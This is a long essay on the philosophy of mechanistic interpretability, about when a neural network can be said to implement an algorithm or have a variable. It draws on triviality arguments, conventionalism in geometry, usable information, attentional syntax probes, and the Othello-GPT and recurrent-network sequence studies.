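Chalmers then showed that an object can meet these demands easily. Suppose it contains a clock, which is any part that reliably steps through a series of states, and a dial, which is any part that stays where someone sets it. Let [i, j] mean clock state i with the dial at setting j. With the dial at 1, the object goes through [1, 1], [2, 1], [3, 1] and so on, and these states can stand for the automaton's actual run. If some automaton state never came up in that run, let [1, 2] stand for it and [2, 2], [3, 2] for the states that follow it. Further dial settings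 can represent any remaining states. The object now satisfies every rule of the automaton, including the rules for runs that never happen. He thinks most physical objects contain a dial, since marks on a rock would count as one.

He eventually answered by asking for more structure. As Geiger, Harding and Icard summarise it, he turned to automata whose states have several components, and required each component to correspond to its own part of the system, with matching causal relations between the parts. Causal abstraction has much the same requirement.

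Geiger, Harding and Icard read Theorem 1 of Sutter and colleagues, which concerns unrestricted maps, as a stronger triviality argument because it still holds under these demands. They think it plausibly applies to earlier causal accounts of implementation too. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes such arguments as relying on the freedom to partition and define a system's states arbitrarily, for instance by joining them with "or".

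The obvious remedy is to exclude contrived states like "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7". Philosophers associate this appeal to naturalness with Godfrey-Smith's *Triviality arguments against functionalism* (2009). His summary in *Online Papers* describes the threat as a dilemma in which a functional description either applies trivially to any complex system or only describes behaviour. Chalmers set the appeal aside because he saw no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could rule out the contrived ones.

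M and M* show why such a distinction is hard to draw. D2 looks contrived if we start from M, because it is XNOR(B1, B2), but B2 looks just as contrived if we start from M*, where it is XNOR(D1, D2). The two definitions have the same form and length, so neither variable is simpler in itself. Nelson Goodman made the same point in the 1950s about the colour words "green" and "grue", each of which looks artificial to someone who grew up with the other.

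Calling D2 the natural variable of M* requires a reason beyond the definitions, such as the fact that D2 has a wire. That is a good reason in a circuit. The nearest thing to a wire in a neural network is a neuron, but Geiger and colleagues could find the two equalities in the trained equality network only after rotating the activations. If only neurons count as natural, that network has no natural variable for either equality.

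### Control as the minimum

Geiger, Harding and Icard propose that a system implements an algorithm only if one can obtain the algorithm by translating the system's variables and then grouping the results. They call this condition "No Computation without Abstraction". It leaves open which class C of translations to allow, so "M* implements M" is incomplete until someone specifies C. M* implements M if C contains the XNOR translation, but not if C contains only the identity.

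They are inclined to accept that any C, even an unrestricted one, gives a true claim of implementation in a minimal sense, because they take explanation to consist in knowing what would happen if things were different, and any translation gives this knowledge. Someone who has the translation for M* can bring about every result that M predicts. The operations also combine properly. If we set B1 to 0 and B2 to 1 in M*, in either order, both D1 and D2 end up at 0, and the output is 0, as M predicts.

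However, they don't think every true claim of this kind explains much. They think the intuition that M* doesn't really implement M comes from our standards for good explanation, especially our wish to predict what a system will do on untested inputs.

Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, argues that we can accept every C without conceding Putnam's point. Putnam's recipe labels the rock's states differently for each automaton, so it doesn't show that the rock implements all of them under one labelling. Curtis-Trudel compares this to Frege's remark that a pile of playing cards has no number until we say what to count. The pile is one pack but 52 cards, and that doesn't make counting trivial. On this view, implementation is a relation between a system, a model and a labelling scheme. Once we fix the scheme, we have to look at the system to find out whether it implements the model.

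For this to help, people need good reasons for choosing one scheme over another. Engineers have such reasons because they build digital circuits to hold two stable voltages, one near 0 and one around 2 or 3 volts, so it makes sense to group voltages that way. Curtis-Trudel suggests that for brains, the reasons will come partly from the known structure and function of the tissue. For interpretability, Salhan and Voudouris's *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes taking them from linguistics and allowing only maps consistent with known rules of the language. This would make hypotheses easier to refute, but a network might process language without following the rules linguists have found.

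The comparison with cards has the same weakness as the one with metres and feet. People who ask whether a network has a variable usually have no map family in mind.

A third circuit shows that a claim relative to a generous C can still have content. This circuit compares A1 with A3 and A2 with A4, then compares the two results, and it gives the same output as M and M* on every input. But in M*, the inputs (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both produce D1 = 1 and D2 = 1, although A1 equals A3 only in the second. So no translation of D1 and D2, however contrived, can recover the variable "A1 equals A3".

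M passes this test because its middle variables sort the inputs into the same four groups as M*'s do. So "M* implements M" is more than a description of behaviour, as long as translations can't also use the inputs. But such clear failures are rare in larger networks.

### Measuring rods and map families

One could go further and treat the choice of C as a convention, in the sense used by some philosophers of geometry. Geiger, Harding and Icard don't compare their account with geometry, and they could accept it without accepting this conventionalist reading of what it might imply.

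Henri Poincaré argued in 1902 that no experiment can show by itself whether space is Euclidean. He imagined a world inside a sphere where all objects shrink as they move away from the centre. A flat version is easier to calculate. Let the world be a disc of radius 1, and let everything at distance r from the centre have 1 − r² times the length it has at the centre. The inhabitants don't notice the shrinking because their measuring rods shrink too. When they measure a circle around the centre with short rods, the ratio of its circumference to its diameter is

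2πr / ( (1 − r²) · ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) ).

The measured ratio of circumference to diameter is about 3.81 for a circle halfway to the edge, instead of 3.14, and about 10.1 for a circle nine-tenths of the way. The inhabitants would conclude that they live in a hyperbolic space, where a circle has a larger circumference than a Euclidean circle of the same diameter. An outsider would say that the disc is flat and the rods shrink. Both descriptions fit every measurement, so Poincaré thought that people choose between them for convenience.

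Hans Reichenbach stated the choice more exactly in the 1920s. Heat expands copper more than steel, so we can detect its effect by comparing rods of different metals. But a "universal force" that affected all materials alike and couldn't be blocked would be undetectable. Reichenbach held that we have to decide by definition whether there are any such forces. If we define them to be zero, a rod keeps its length wherever we move it, and we can then measure the geometry of space.

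On the conventionalist reading, a record of what every neuron in a network does on every input and under every intervention corresponds to the rod measurements, and the map family corresponds to the rule for rods. Researchers can make this record, but it doesn't determine on its own whether the network has a variable. Once they adopt a map family, the record settles the question, and the answer may surprise them. Other researchers who adopt a different family and get a different answer haven't made a mistake about the network.

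On this reading, a complicated translation is like a universal force. We can keep almost any algorithm, whatever the neurons do, by choosing the right translation, just as we can keep Euclidean geometry, whatever our measuring rods show, by assuming the right force. The third layer of the equality network, where linear and non-linear maps disagreed, would be a typical case. A conventionalist would say that no further fact makes either verdict correct.

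### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

A familiar complaint about conventionalism is that it shows only that our words are conventional. We could have used "length" for some other quantity, but this is true of every word, and we learn nothing about space from it. Putnam raised this objection in the 1960s against a later conventionalist, Adolf Grünbaum.

The complaint seems largely right about M*. Everyone can agree on what M* does under every operation, so any remaining disagreement about whether it "has B2" is about what that phrase means. M* doesn't have B2 if the phrase means that a wire carries B2, but it does if the phrase means that someone can recover B2 and set it.

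Conventionalists about geometry can answer this complaint better than conventionalists about variables can. We can compare the lengths of two rods only by bringing them together, so the claim that two distant rods are equal goes beyond anything we can observe. Nothing inside a neural network is unobservable in this way. The conventionalist about variables therefore can't appeal to a lack of evidence, and can say only that "does the network have this variable?" combines several different questions.

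Which question people have in mind still matters, because they draw conclusions from the answer. M* has B1 by any standard, since D1 carries it on every input, but a fault in D1 does not change the output. Someone who hears that M* has B1 might expect such a fault to change the output.

Critics of Poincaré also point out that rival descriptions can differ in simplicity. He expected physicists always to keep Euclidean geometry because it is the simplest. Einstein gave it up in general relativity because a more complicated geometry made the theory as a whole simpler. So we should compare each combination of geometry and forces as a whole, or in our case each combination of algorithm and translation.

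This comparison easily favours a rotation over a lookup table, but it doesn't decide the case of M*. If all gates have two inputs, M takes three gates and the translation adds one, for a total of four. M* described in its own variables also takes four, because D2 alone needs three. If four-input gates count as basic, M* takes only two. So which package is simpler depends on which gates we treat as basic, and simplicity was supposed to settle that kind of choice.

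A convention can be consistent and still work badly. If we defined equal times by one person's pulse, every process in the universe would slow down by our clock whenever that person ran upstairs. We could still state the laws of nature without contradiction, but they would be far more complicated. A map family that aligns an algorithm just as well with an untrained network as with a trained one is a similarly bad convention. Its results are consistent, but they don't help anyone tell the two networks apart.

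A conventionalist can accept all this, since conventions can be better or worse without being true or false. But some conventions work better because of facts that nobody decided. A pendulum is a better clock than a pulse, for example, because pendulums, planets and vibrating crystals all keep time with one another. If a map family worked well for a comparable reason, it would be odd to call choosing it a mere convention.

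### The realist's reply

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) distinguishes how we interpret a system from what it implements. We may choose what a system's states mean, but it doesn't follow that we choose its causal structure. One of Curtis-Trudel's examples supports this. A circuit outputs 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts stands for 1, the circuit computes AND, and if 0 volts stands for 1, it computes OR. The input voltages affect the output voltage in the same way under either labelling.

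The reply works less well for M and M*, because the translation between them does more than change labels. In M*, D1 has no effect on C. After the translation, B1 does affect C, even though B1 and D1 have the same value on every input. The effects differ because changing only D1 means keeping D2 fixed, whereas changing only B1 means keeping B2 fixed. Similarly, the amount of heat needed to warm a gas by one degree depends on whether we keep its volume or its pressure fixed. Both effects are facts about the circuit, just as both amounts of heat are facts about the gas. But realists can't speak of the causal structure of M* until they say which variables it relates.

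For neural networks, they can appeal to the way the network computes. The next layer usually begins by multiplying the activation h by a matrix of weights W. For any invertible matrix R,

W h = (W R⁻¹)(R h).

If we describe the activation in rotated coordinates and adjust the weights to match, the next layer still only multiplies by weights and adds. This isn't true of the XNOR translation, because in ordinary arithmetic XNOR(D1, D2) is 1 − D1 − D2 + 2·D1·D2, which contains a product of two activations that a matrix of weights can't compute. We therefore have a reason, independent of how well either one scores, to allow rotations and exclude this translation.

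The reason for the exclusion depends on facts about the network. In arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, XNOR(D1, D2) equals 1 + D1 + D2. If a machine added this way, the translation between M and M* would be as acceptable as a rotation. Neural networks add real numbers, so the exclusion is justified for them.

But this argument covers only the step out of a layer. In many networks, the step into the layer ends with a non-linear function that acts on each neuron separately. This function treats the original neurons differently from rotated coordinates, which is a reason to prefer the identity map. A realist who relies on how the network computes therefore has some support for both families, and still has to explain why one should count for more.

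## A probe built like an attention head: what the next component can read

The realist found some support for both rotations and the identity map in how a network computes. To choose between them, the realist could look only at how later components read a layer's activation. The rest of the network can use a variable only if some later component can extract it from the activation, so an analyst could allow only maps whose coordinates a later component could compute. The network's design would then determine the map family, and nobody would have to choose a limit on complexity.

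Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) proposed such a rule for probes in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*. They argue that a probe should have the same form as the component that will read the activation. A linear probe is right for the last layer, because the network itself applies one weight matrix there and converts the results into probabilities. Elsewhere a different component reads the activation, so the probe should have a different form. Earlier researchers proposed using either the most powerful probe available, to measure everything an activation contains, or the simplest accurate one, to measure how easily the information can be extracted. Neither probe measures what the network itself could do with the information.

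### Information relative to a reader

By Claude Shannon's standard measure of information, an opponent's encrypted messages contain as much information about their plans as the plain text would, because unlimited computation could decrypt them. But someone who intercepts the messages and can't break the code can't use that information.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to motivate a measure that depends on the reader. Let V be a family of readers. Each reader f takes an activation r and assigns a probability f[r](a) to every possible value a of some property A. The uncertainty that remains after reading is

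H_V(A | R) = inf over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[r](a),

where "inf" means the lowest value that readers in V can reach or approach, and the average runs over activations paired with the true value of A. H_V(A) is the same quantity for readers that don't see the activation. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(R → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A | R).

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's measure, but it can be much lower for smaller families. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that an activation may contain a lot of information about a property yet little that is usable, if the encoding is highly non-linear.

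Training a probe estimates this quantity, because gradient descent searches V for the reader with the lowest average loss. *Conditional probing* (2021) had already interpreted probes this way, and Pimentel and colleagues added a rule for choosing V.

Processing data can never add to its Shannon information, but it can make more of that information usable, as decrypting a message does. A layer of a network can therefore create usable information, even though everything it works with was already in the input.

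### Reading syntax with an attention head

In a transformer, each word has its own activation, and attention heads are the only components that can look at several words at once. A head has two weight matrices, K and Q, and gives every pair of words i and j the score

(K r_i) · (Q r_j).

It then converts each word's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Many researchers had claimed that transformers use syntax to compute these weights, so Pimentel and colleagues tested how much syntax a head could extract.

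The probe tests for a sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "the dog barked", "the" depends on "dog" and "dog" depends on "barked". The probe is an attention head whose new matrices, K and Q, were trained on the activations of a frozen model. It computes a tree's probability by multiplying the weights on the tree's links and dividing by the sum of these products over all possible trees. A sentence of 15 words, the average for English in the data, has 15¹⁴ possible trees, or about 3 × 10¹⁶, but a theorem about determinants gives the sum without listing them.

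They applied the probe to three language models that are small by today's standards: multilingual BERT, in Basque, English, Tamil and Turkish, and RoBERTa and ALBERT, in English only. For comparison, they trained a deep network to predict the trees and used it to estimate the total information about the tree, which came to 31.2 bits per English sentence.

| Model | Best layer | Bits an attention head could extract | Share of the estimated total |
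|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |

The pattern was similar in the other three languages, although the total was only about 15 bits in Turkish, perhaps because the Turkish sentences were the shortest.

Forcing K and Q to be equal, as earlier syntax probes in effect did, makes the score for i and j the same as the score for j and i. This narrower probe extracted at most 23 bits in English. Its map family is more restricted than that of a real attention head, so it missed about 5 bits that a head could read.

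The second comparison used an untrained transformer with BERT's architecture, and the attentional probe could no longer extract most of the syntax. The most flexible alignment maps had failed this kind of calibration test. The attentional probe passed it, and the limit on the probe came from the design of attention heads, not from the test. However, the probe only reads activations, whereas an alignment map has to support interventions.

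### Two versions of the thesis

One could draw a strong or a weak conclusion about variables from this principle. The strong thesis is that variables are decoder-relative, meaning that a layer has a variable only with respect to some class of readers in the network, and there is no further question of whether the layer has it independently of any reader. The weak thesis is that readability is evidence that the network has a variable, though other evidence could outweigh it.

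Either thesis helps distinguish the variables of the circuits M and M*, whose definitions gave no reason to call one set more natural than the other. The output of M* is a copy of D2, so its last component reads only D2. D2 shows whether B1 and B2 are equal. If the four inputs are independent fair bits, B2 is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of D2, so D2 provides no usable information about B2. The last gate of M takes both B1 and B2 as inputs. This difference doesn't depend on which circuit we describe first.

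### Is XOR present or computed next?

A harder case is a layer with two neurons that carry independent fair bits, a and b. Does this layer have the variable a XOR b?

A linear reader computes u·a + v·b + c, for some numbers u, v and c, and outputs 1 if the result is above zero and 0 otherwise. To read XOR, it must output 1 for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), so v + c and u + c must both be above zero. Adding these gives u + v + 2c > 0. It must also output 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so c and u + v + c must both be zero or below. Adding these gives u + v + 2c ≤ 0. These two inequalities contradict each other, so no linear reader can extract XOR.

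A reader with one non-linear step can. ReLU is a common non-linear function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves others unchanged, and a + b − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1) equals a XOR b:

| a | b | a + b | ReLU(a + b − 1) | a + b − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A linear reader can do no better than give each answer a probability of one half, so the usable information is 0 bits. For readers with one ReLU step, it is the full 1 bit. If the next layer computes ReLU(a + b − 1) and passes on a + b, a linear reader can get the full bit from that layer.

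Whether XOR is available in this layer depends on what reads the layer. For a linear reader, this layer has only the ingredients, and the next layer computes XOR. That describes the network's work well, and Xu and colleagues would say that the next layer creates usable information. If the reader is the whole next block, including its ReLU, XOR is already available in this layer.

The choice of reader matters less when the network has only one step left. In the third layer of the equality network, linear and non-linear maps gave different results on whether the two equalities were still separate. If a single weight matrix turns that layer into the answer, as is usual in such networks, the only remaining reader is linear. A linear reader can't compare two truth values that each have their own coordinate, because the comparison is XOR with the answer reversed. The network answers correctly,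 so it must have made the comparison by layer 3. A flexible map may still recover the two equalities from that layer, but no remaining component could compare them. This favours the explanation that the equalities have merged, which the interchange scores alone couldn't establish.

### Which component is the reader?

Earlier in a network, more steps remain, so "the next component" could mean the next matrix, the next block or everything that follows.

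If we treat the next matrix as the next component, we get the linear family of maps at every layer. This justifies linear maps without relying on their scores, but the same argument applies to almost every network, so it tells us little about how a particular network encodes its variables. Restricting the maps to linear ones may also be too strict, since some recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, seem to decode their own states non-linearly.

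Asking what the whole rest of the network can read has the opposite problem. The later layers of the equality network work out whether x1 equals x2, so by this standard the raw input would already have that variable before the network had done anything. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) discuss the same consequence for vision in their review *Use and usability*. A person's brain can work out which object the eye is looking at, so the retina could be said to represent the object's identity for that person, though not for an eavesdropper with less computing power. They compare this to an encrypted file, which represents its original contents only for someone with the key. The comparison is coherent, but this standard can't distinguish a variable the network has computed from one it will compute later.

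Pimentel and colleagues also give a practical reason to avoid very large readers. A probe's measured loss includes error from imperfect training, and for a reader as complex as the whole of BERT, this error would probably be larger than the effect of restricting the reader. The measurement would then mostly reflect how well the probe had trained.

The next block is a reasonable compromise. Its width and non-linear function are part of the network's design, so they provide a bound on complexity that alignment maps lacked. But different components may read the same layer and support different families. The XNOR translation between M and M* was excluded because a weight matrix can't multiply two activations. An attention head can, because its score multiplies numbers from one word's activation by numbers from another's. If D1 and D2 took the values 1 and −1 and belonged to different words, a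 head could compute XNOR(D1, D2) as D1·D2. The argument for excluding the translation for an ordinary layer would therefore not apply to this head.

A defender of the strong thesis can reply that we should always name the reader. "The next matrix can't extract XOR from this layer" and "the next block can" are both true, and neither depends on a convention. "This layer has XOR", with no reader named, is still stipulated, because both readers are part of the network and only one of them can extract XOR. But this dispute is about where the network has XOR, and both sides agree that it has XOR one layer later.

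### Readable information that the network doesn't use

Pimentel and colleagues gave their probe the same form as BERT's attention heads, but not the same weights. When they kept BERT's trained weights and checked the trees its own heads would give, none came close to a syntax tree. Each head might use part of the syntax, but the experiment doesn't show whether BERT uses the trees at all.

So their word "could" refers to a head that BERT might have had. A related gap appears when a network learns a second task and forgets the first. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) attributes this forgetting partly to a mismatch between features and the components that read them. Suppose a layer encodes a feature along one direction, and a later component reads along the same direction. If further training rotates the feature by 60° but doesn't change the component, the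 component reads the feature at half strength, since cos 60° is 0.5. After a 90° rotation, it reads nothing. A new probe could still recover the feature perfectly, provided the feature hasn't come to overlap with others. Masip and colleagues call how well a new probe could recover the feature its inherent readability, and how well the existing component reads it the actual readout quality.

Baker and colleagues make similar distinctions for brains and artificial networks. An internal state may carry information, the information may be relevant to the system's goals, it may be in a format that a later component can use, and the system may use it. None of these guarantees the next. The texture of a maze's walls might be easy to decode from a rat's brain even if the rat navigates without it. Neuroscientists often use a linear decoder as a stand-in for a later brain area, but this tests only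 whether the information is in a usable format, not whether the brain uses it.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects real cases of this gap. Researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. Language models can also encode linguistic properties they don't need for their training task.

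The three criteria that Geiger, Harding and Icard apply to M* (information, use and misrepresentation) come from earlier work on language models. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, divides a model at some layer into an encoder, which produces the activation, and a decoder, which turns it into the output. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. For this explanation to be good, the activation must carry information about parts of speech, the decoder must use that information, and the activation must lead the decoder to treat the noun as a verb. An attentional probe can provide evidence only that the activation carries the information.

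*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's criteria tie a representation to a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general. It also rejects misrepresentation as a criterion, arguing that a representation doesn't explain anything by itself, whether it is right or wrong. The use criterion survives both objections, and D1 fails it in M*, where the output doesn't depend on D1.

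These cases undermine the strong thesis if "reader" means a component that the network could have had. The weak thesis holds up better, because if no possible head of a given form can extract a variable, no actual head of that form extracts it. A negative result from the right kind of probe is therefore stronger evidence than a positive one, though several heads together might still extract what no single head can.

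Interchange interventions can supply the missing evidence that the model uses a variable. An analyst could allow only maps whose variables the next component can read, and then run the interventions. The readout requirement would rule out some of the maps that the complexity bound was supposed to rule out.

### A reader doesn't say what to write

To carry out a swap, the analyst also has to write a new value into the activation, and limiting what a component can read doesn't determine how. In the two-bit layer, changing XOR from 0 to 1 on the input (0, 0) could mean writing (0, 1) or (1, 0). The choice doesn't affect a component that reads only XOR, but it can affect one that also reads a.

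The problem arises for linear readers as well. Suppose a layer has neurons h1 and h2, one later component reads h1, and another reads h1 + h2. Adding 1 to h1 raises both readings by 1, whereas also subtracting 1 from h2 leaves the second reading unchanged. The first component would respond to both changes in the same way, so its response gives no reason to prefer either. Swapping along a fixed direction, as a rotation does, would change h1 alone, simply because that is the shortest change.

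In this example, the second reader provides the missing constraint, so there is only one way to change one reading and keep the other. But a transformer layer usually has many readers, and if a third component here read h2, no change could affect the first reading alone.

In *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, Shu (2026) reduced by 10% the response of 384 units in an image classifier to a change in the background. This increased the background's average effect on one reading of the output, a comparison between two classes, and decreased it on another such comparison. For a second group of units, the pattern was reversed. The shifts were very small, at most about 0.0004 on the scale of the model's scores, so they illustrate the problem without showing that it matters much in practice.

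One could also restrict writing to activations that the earlier components can produce. This would exclude the lookup table for the two-neuron XOR network but not the translation for M*. The readout requirement excludes that translation, so the two restrictions together exclude both. But they still allow more than one way of writing whenever several ordinary activations read out as the same value.

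### Who chooses the decoder?

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes usable information as "observer-relative". If the observer chooses V, the strong thesis seems to lead back to conventionalism, except that the observer is choosing readers instead of maps.

*Readout Representation* (Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) defines an activation h as representing a signal s exactly when s = π(h), where π is a readout procedure. In the paper's experiments, π searches for an input whose activation matches h as closely as possible. This search recovered images from activations of an image-recognition network even after the researchers added a lot of noise, so on the paper's definition a single image corresponds to a large region of activations. But the researchers chose the search procedure, and no component of the network runs it.

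However, a property can be relative without depending on our choices. Grass is digestible for cows but not for people, and this isn't a matter of convention. Similarly, whether a particular attention head can extract a variable is a fact about the head and the activation, so the term "observer-relative" is misleading if the observer is part of the network.

Baker and colleagues suggest where this reply is strongest. Researchers who assume different types of decoder can disagree about what a system represents with no way to settle it, because each describes what a different hypothetical reader could use. Studying the system's actual decoder brings the question closer to one about actual use. This removes most of the freedom, but the restriction then adds less of its own, since an analyst who knows exactly what the decoder does with an activation already knows much of what the alignment map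 was supposed to reveal.

We can still define the decoder by an attention head's design, which engineers chose before training, or by its weights, which came from training. If V contains every possible head with BERT's design, BERT makes about 90% of the estimated syntactic information available to a head. If V contains only heads with BERT's trained weights, no single head recovers anything close to a syntax tree. Both results are facts about BERT, so "BERT has a syntax tree in layer 7" is ambiguous unless we specify V.

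## The Othello board and stored sequences: two ways to respond when a linear map fails

Researchers rarely know in advance how the rest of a network will use a layer's activations, so they usually start with linear maps. When a linear map fails, the network may track a slightly different variable from the one they proposed, or it may encode the proposed variable in a way that no linear map can capture. They can therefore change either the variable or the family of maps. Researchers studying a network trained on the board game Othello changed the variable, while others studying some small networks that repeat sequences changed the family of maps.

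### Black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves from the list of moves so far. It had eight layers and activations of 512 numbers. Each move in its input was only a name for one of the 60 squares where players can place discs, and the input did not indicate that there was a board or which squares were next to each other.

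After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, Othello-GPT's first choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. A model trained on the remaining games still chose an illegal move 0.02% of the time.

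They then trained probes to read off whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time in every layer, not much better than on an untrained model, where the lowest error rate was 26.7%. Two-layer non-linear probes got the error rate down to 1.7%. Their extra flexibility doesn't explain the difference, because on the untrained model they did only about 1 to 2.5 percentage points better than linear ones.

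Li and colleagues also tested whether the model used this information. They adjusted its activations by gradient descent until the non-linear probe decoded one square as changed, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked even for boards that can't arise in legal play, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but not linearly.

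In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same model but changed the labels, calling a disc "mine" if it belonged to the current player and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Because players alternate, a disc that is "mine" at one move is "yours" at the next, unless it is flipped. Linear probes could predict these labels almost perfectly. To flip a disc, they only had to add the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations. The table gives the best accuracy in any layer and the average number of errors after an edit.

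| Probe | Labels | Accuracy | Errors after flipping a disc | Errors after erasing a disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% | | |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 98.7% | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| No edit | | | 2.72 | 2.73 |

The new labels explain why the first linear probes failed. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is the current player, or if it is "yours" and White is the current player. Colour is therefore the XNOR of "mine" and "Black is the current player", which a linear probe cannot compute from those two variables. A linear probe can still tell whether a square is empty. Squares were empty about 53% of the time in Li and colleagues' data, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 76% of the time, close to the 75% in the table.

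Othello-GPT does encode colour linearly on half of the data. When Black is the current player, "black" and "mine" mean the same thing, so a linear probe trained only on those moves could recover the colours. Whether the model encodes colour linearly therefore depends on which positions are included.

The edits don't show whether the model stores colours or "mine" and "yours". Each edit changes one square and keeps the current player the same, so if that player is Black, turning a white disc black is the same edit as turning "yours" into "mine". Changing whose turn it is would distinguish the two accounts. If the model stores colours, this change should turn every "mine" into "yours" and leave the colours as they are, but if it stores "mine" and "yours", the colours should change instead.

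Other evidence also supports the labels "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, which would help the model keep track of the two sides. The labels also suit the rules, since a move is legal if it traps "yours" between "mine", whichever colour the current player has. But the board doesn't fully explain how the model predicts moves. In the second half of a game, the model often got all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the full board, so it may have a shortcut for crowded boards.

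*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) later extended the result to seven language models trained on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board and represent it in similar ways. The board representation is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one network, but this doesn't settle how any of these models encode the colour of a disc.

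### Sequences stored by size

A recurrent network stores information about a sequence in a single list of numbers called its state. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to read up to nine symbols drawn at random from a set of 30, and then repeat them. The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), which have adjustable gates that control how much of each new input enters the state. The smallest network, with a state of 48 numbers, repeated 95% of sequences without a mistake, and those with 128 or more numbers were almost perfect.

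To repeat a sequence, a network has to remember which symbol was in each position. Csordás and colleagues first looked for a separate linear subspace for each position, using a variant of distributed alignment search that also learned how many coordinates each position should get. This worked only for the largest networks. They then kept the linear maps but changed the variables to pairs of neighbouring symbols. Pairs would be useful to these networks because each output becomes the next input, so a network that has just produced "A" could find the next symbol in the pair that begins with "A". This worked for the medium-sized networks too, but not for the smallest ones. They changed the map family only after trying both sets of variables. The table shows how often each kind of intervention made the network produce exactly the intended sequence.

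| Numbers in the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, single symbols | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Linear, pairs of symbols | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Non-linear, single symbols | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The idea for the third row came from looking at the gates. In the largest network, different gates closed sharply at different positions, so each symbol stayed in its own group of neurons. In the network with 64 numbers, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each symbol entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before it. Csordás and colleagues called this an onion representation, because the symbols lie in layers of different sizes around the same point.

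A simplified model from their appendix shows how such a code works. Each symbol has its own direction, and the network multiplies the first symbol by 1, the second by 0.4 and the third by 0.16, then adds them up. Suppose the symbols are A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (0, 0, 1). The sequence A, B, A becomes

1·A + 0.4·B + 0.16·A = (1.16, 0.4, 0).

To recover the sequence, the network outputs the symbol with the largest number. It then receives that symbol back as input and subtracts it at the right scale, which exposes the next one.

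| Step | State | Output | What the network subtracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.16, 0.4, 0) | A | 1·A |
| 2 | (0.16, 0.4, 0) | B | 0.4·B |
| 3 | (0.16, 0, 0) | A | 0.16·A |

Apart from rounding, this works for sequences of any length as long as each scale is less than half the one before, because the later symbols then add up to less than the current one.

A linear swap can't change one position at a time in this code. Changing the first symbol from A to B changes the state by B − A, and making the same change to the third symbol changes it by 0.16·(B − A), which lies in the same direction. Any linear map that transfers the first change in full also transfers the second in full, so a swap meant for the first symbol also swaps the third.

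The edit that Csordás and colleagues designed adds the difference between the new symbol and the old one, at the scale of the chosen position. To replace B with C in the example, we add 0.4·(C − B) and get (1.16, 0, 0.4), which the network reads as A, C, A. In the real networks, they learned a direction for every symbol and gave every neuron its own scale at position j,

s = g·γʲ + β·j + b,

where g, γ, β and b are learned. The exponential term does most of the work. When they fixed γ and β at 1, accuracy on the network with 64 numbers fell from 87% to 21%.

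The edit itself is just addition, like the one for Othello-GPT. Finding out which symbol to subtract is non-linear, because it requires removing all the earlier ones first. In the experiment, the researchers knew the old symbol from the input, so they didn't have to read it from the state. This gives the edit an advantage over an ordinary interchange intervention, which has only the two activations.

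However, other tests support the onion account. Csordás and colleagues trained several probes to recover whole sequences from the network with 64 numbers. A linear probe got 1% of them right, and an ordinary non-linear probe got 4%. A new GRU got 25% without its own outputs as inputs and 98% with them. A probe built to peel off one layer at a time got 97%. To recover most of the sequences, a non-linear map had to copy the way the network decodes its own state, which also makes such a map a good fit for the readout criterion.

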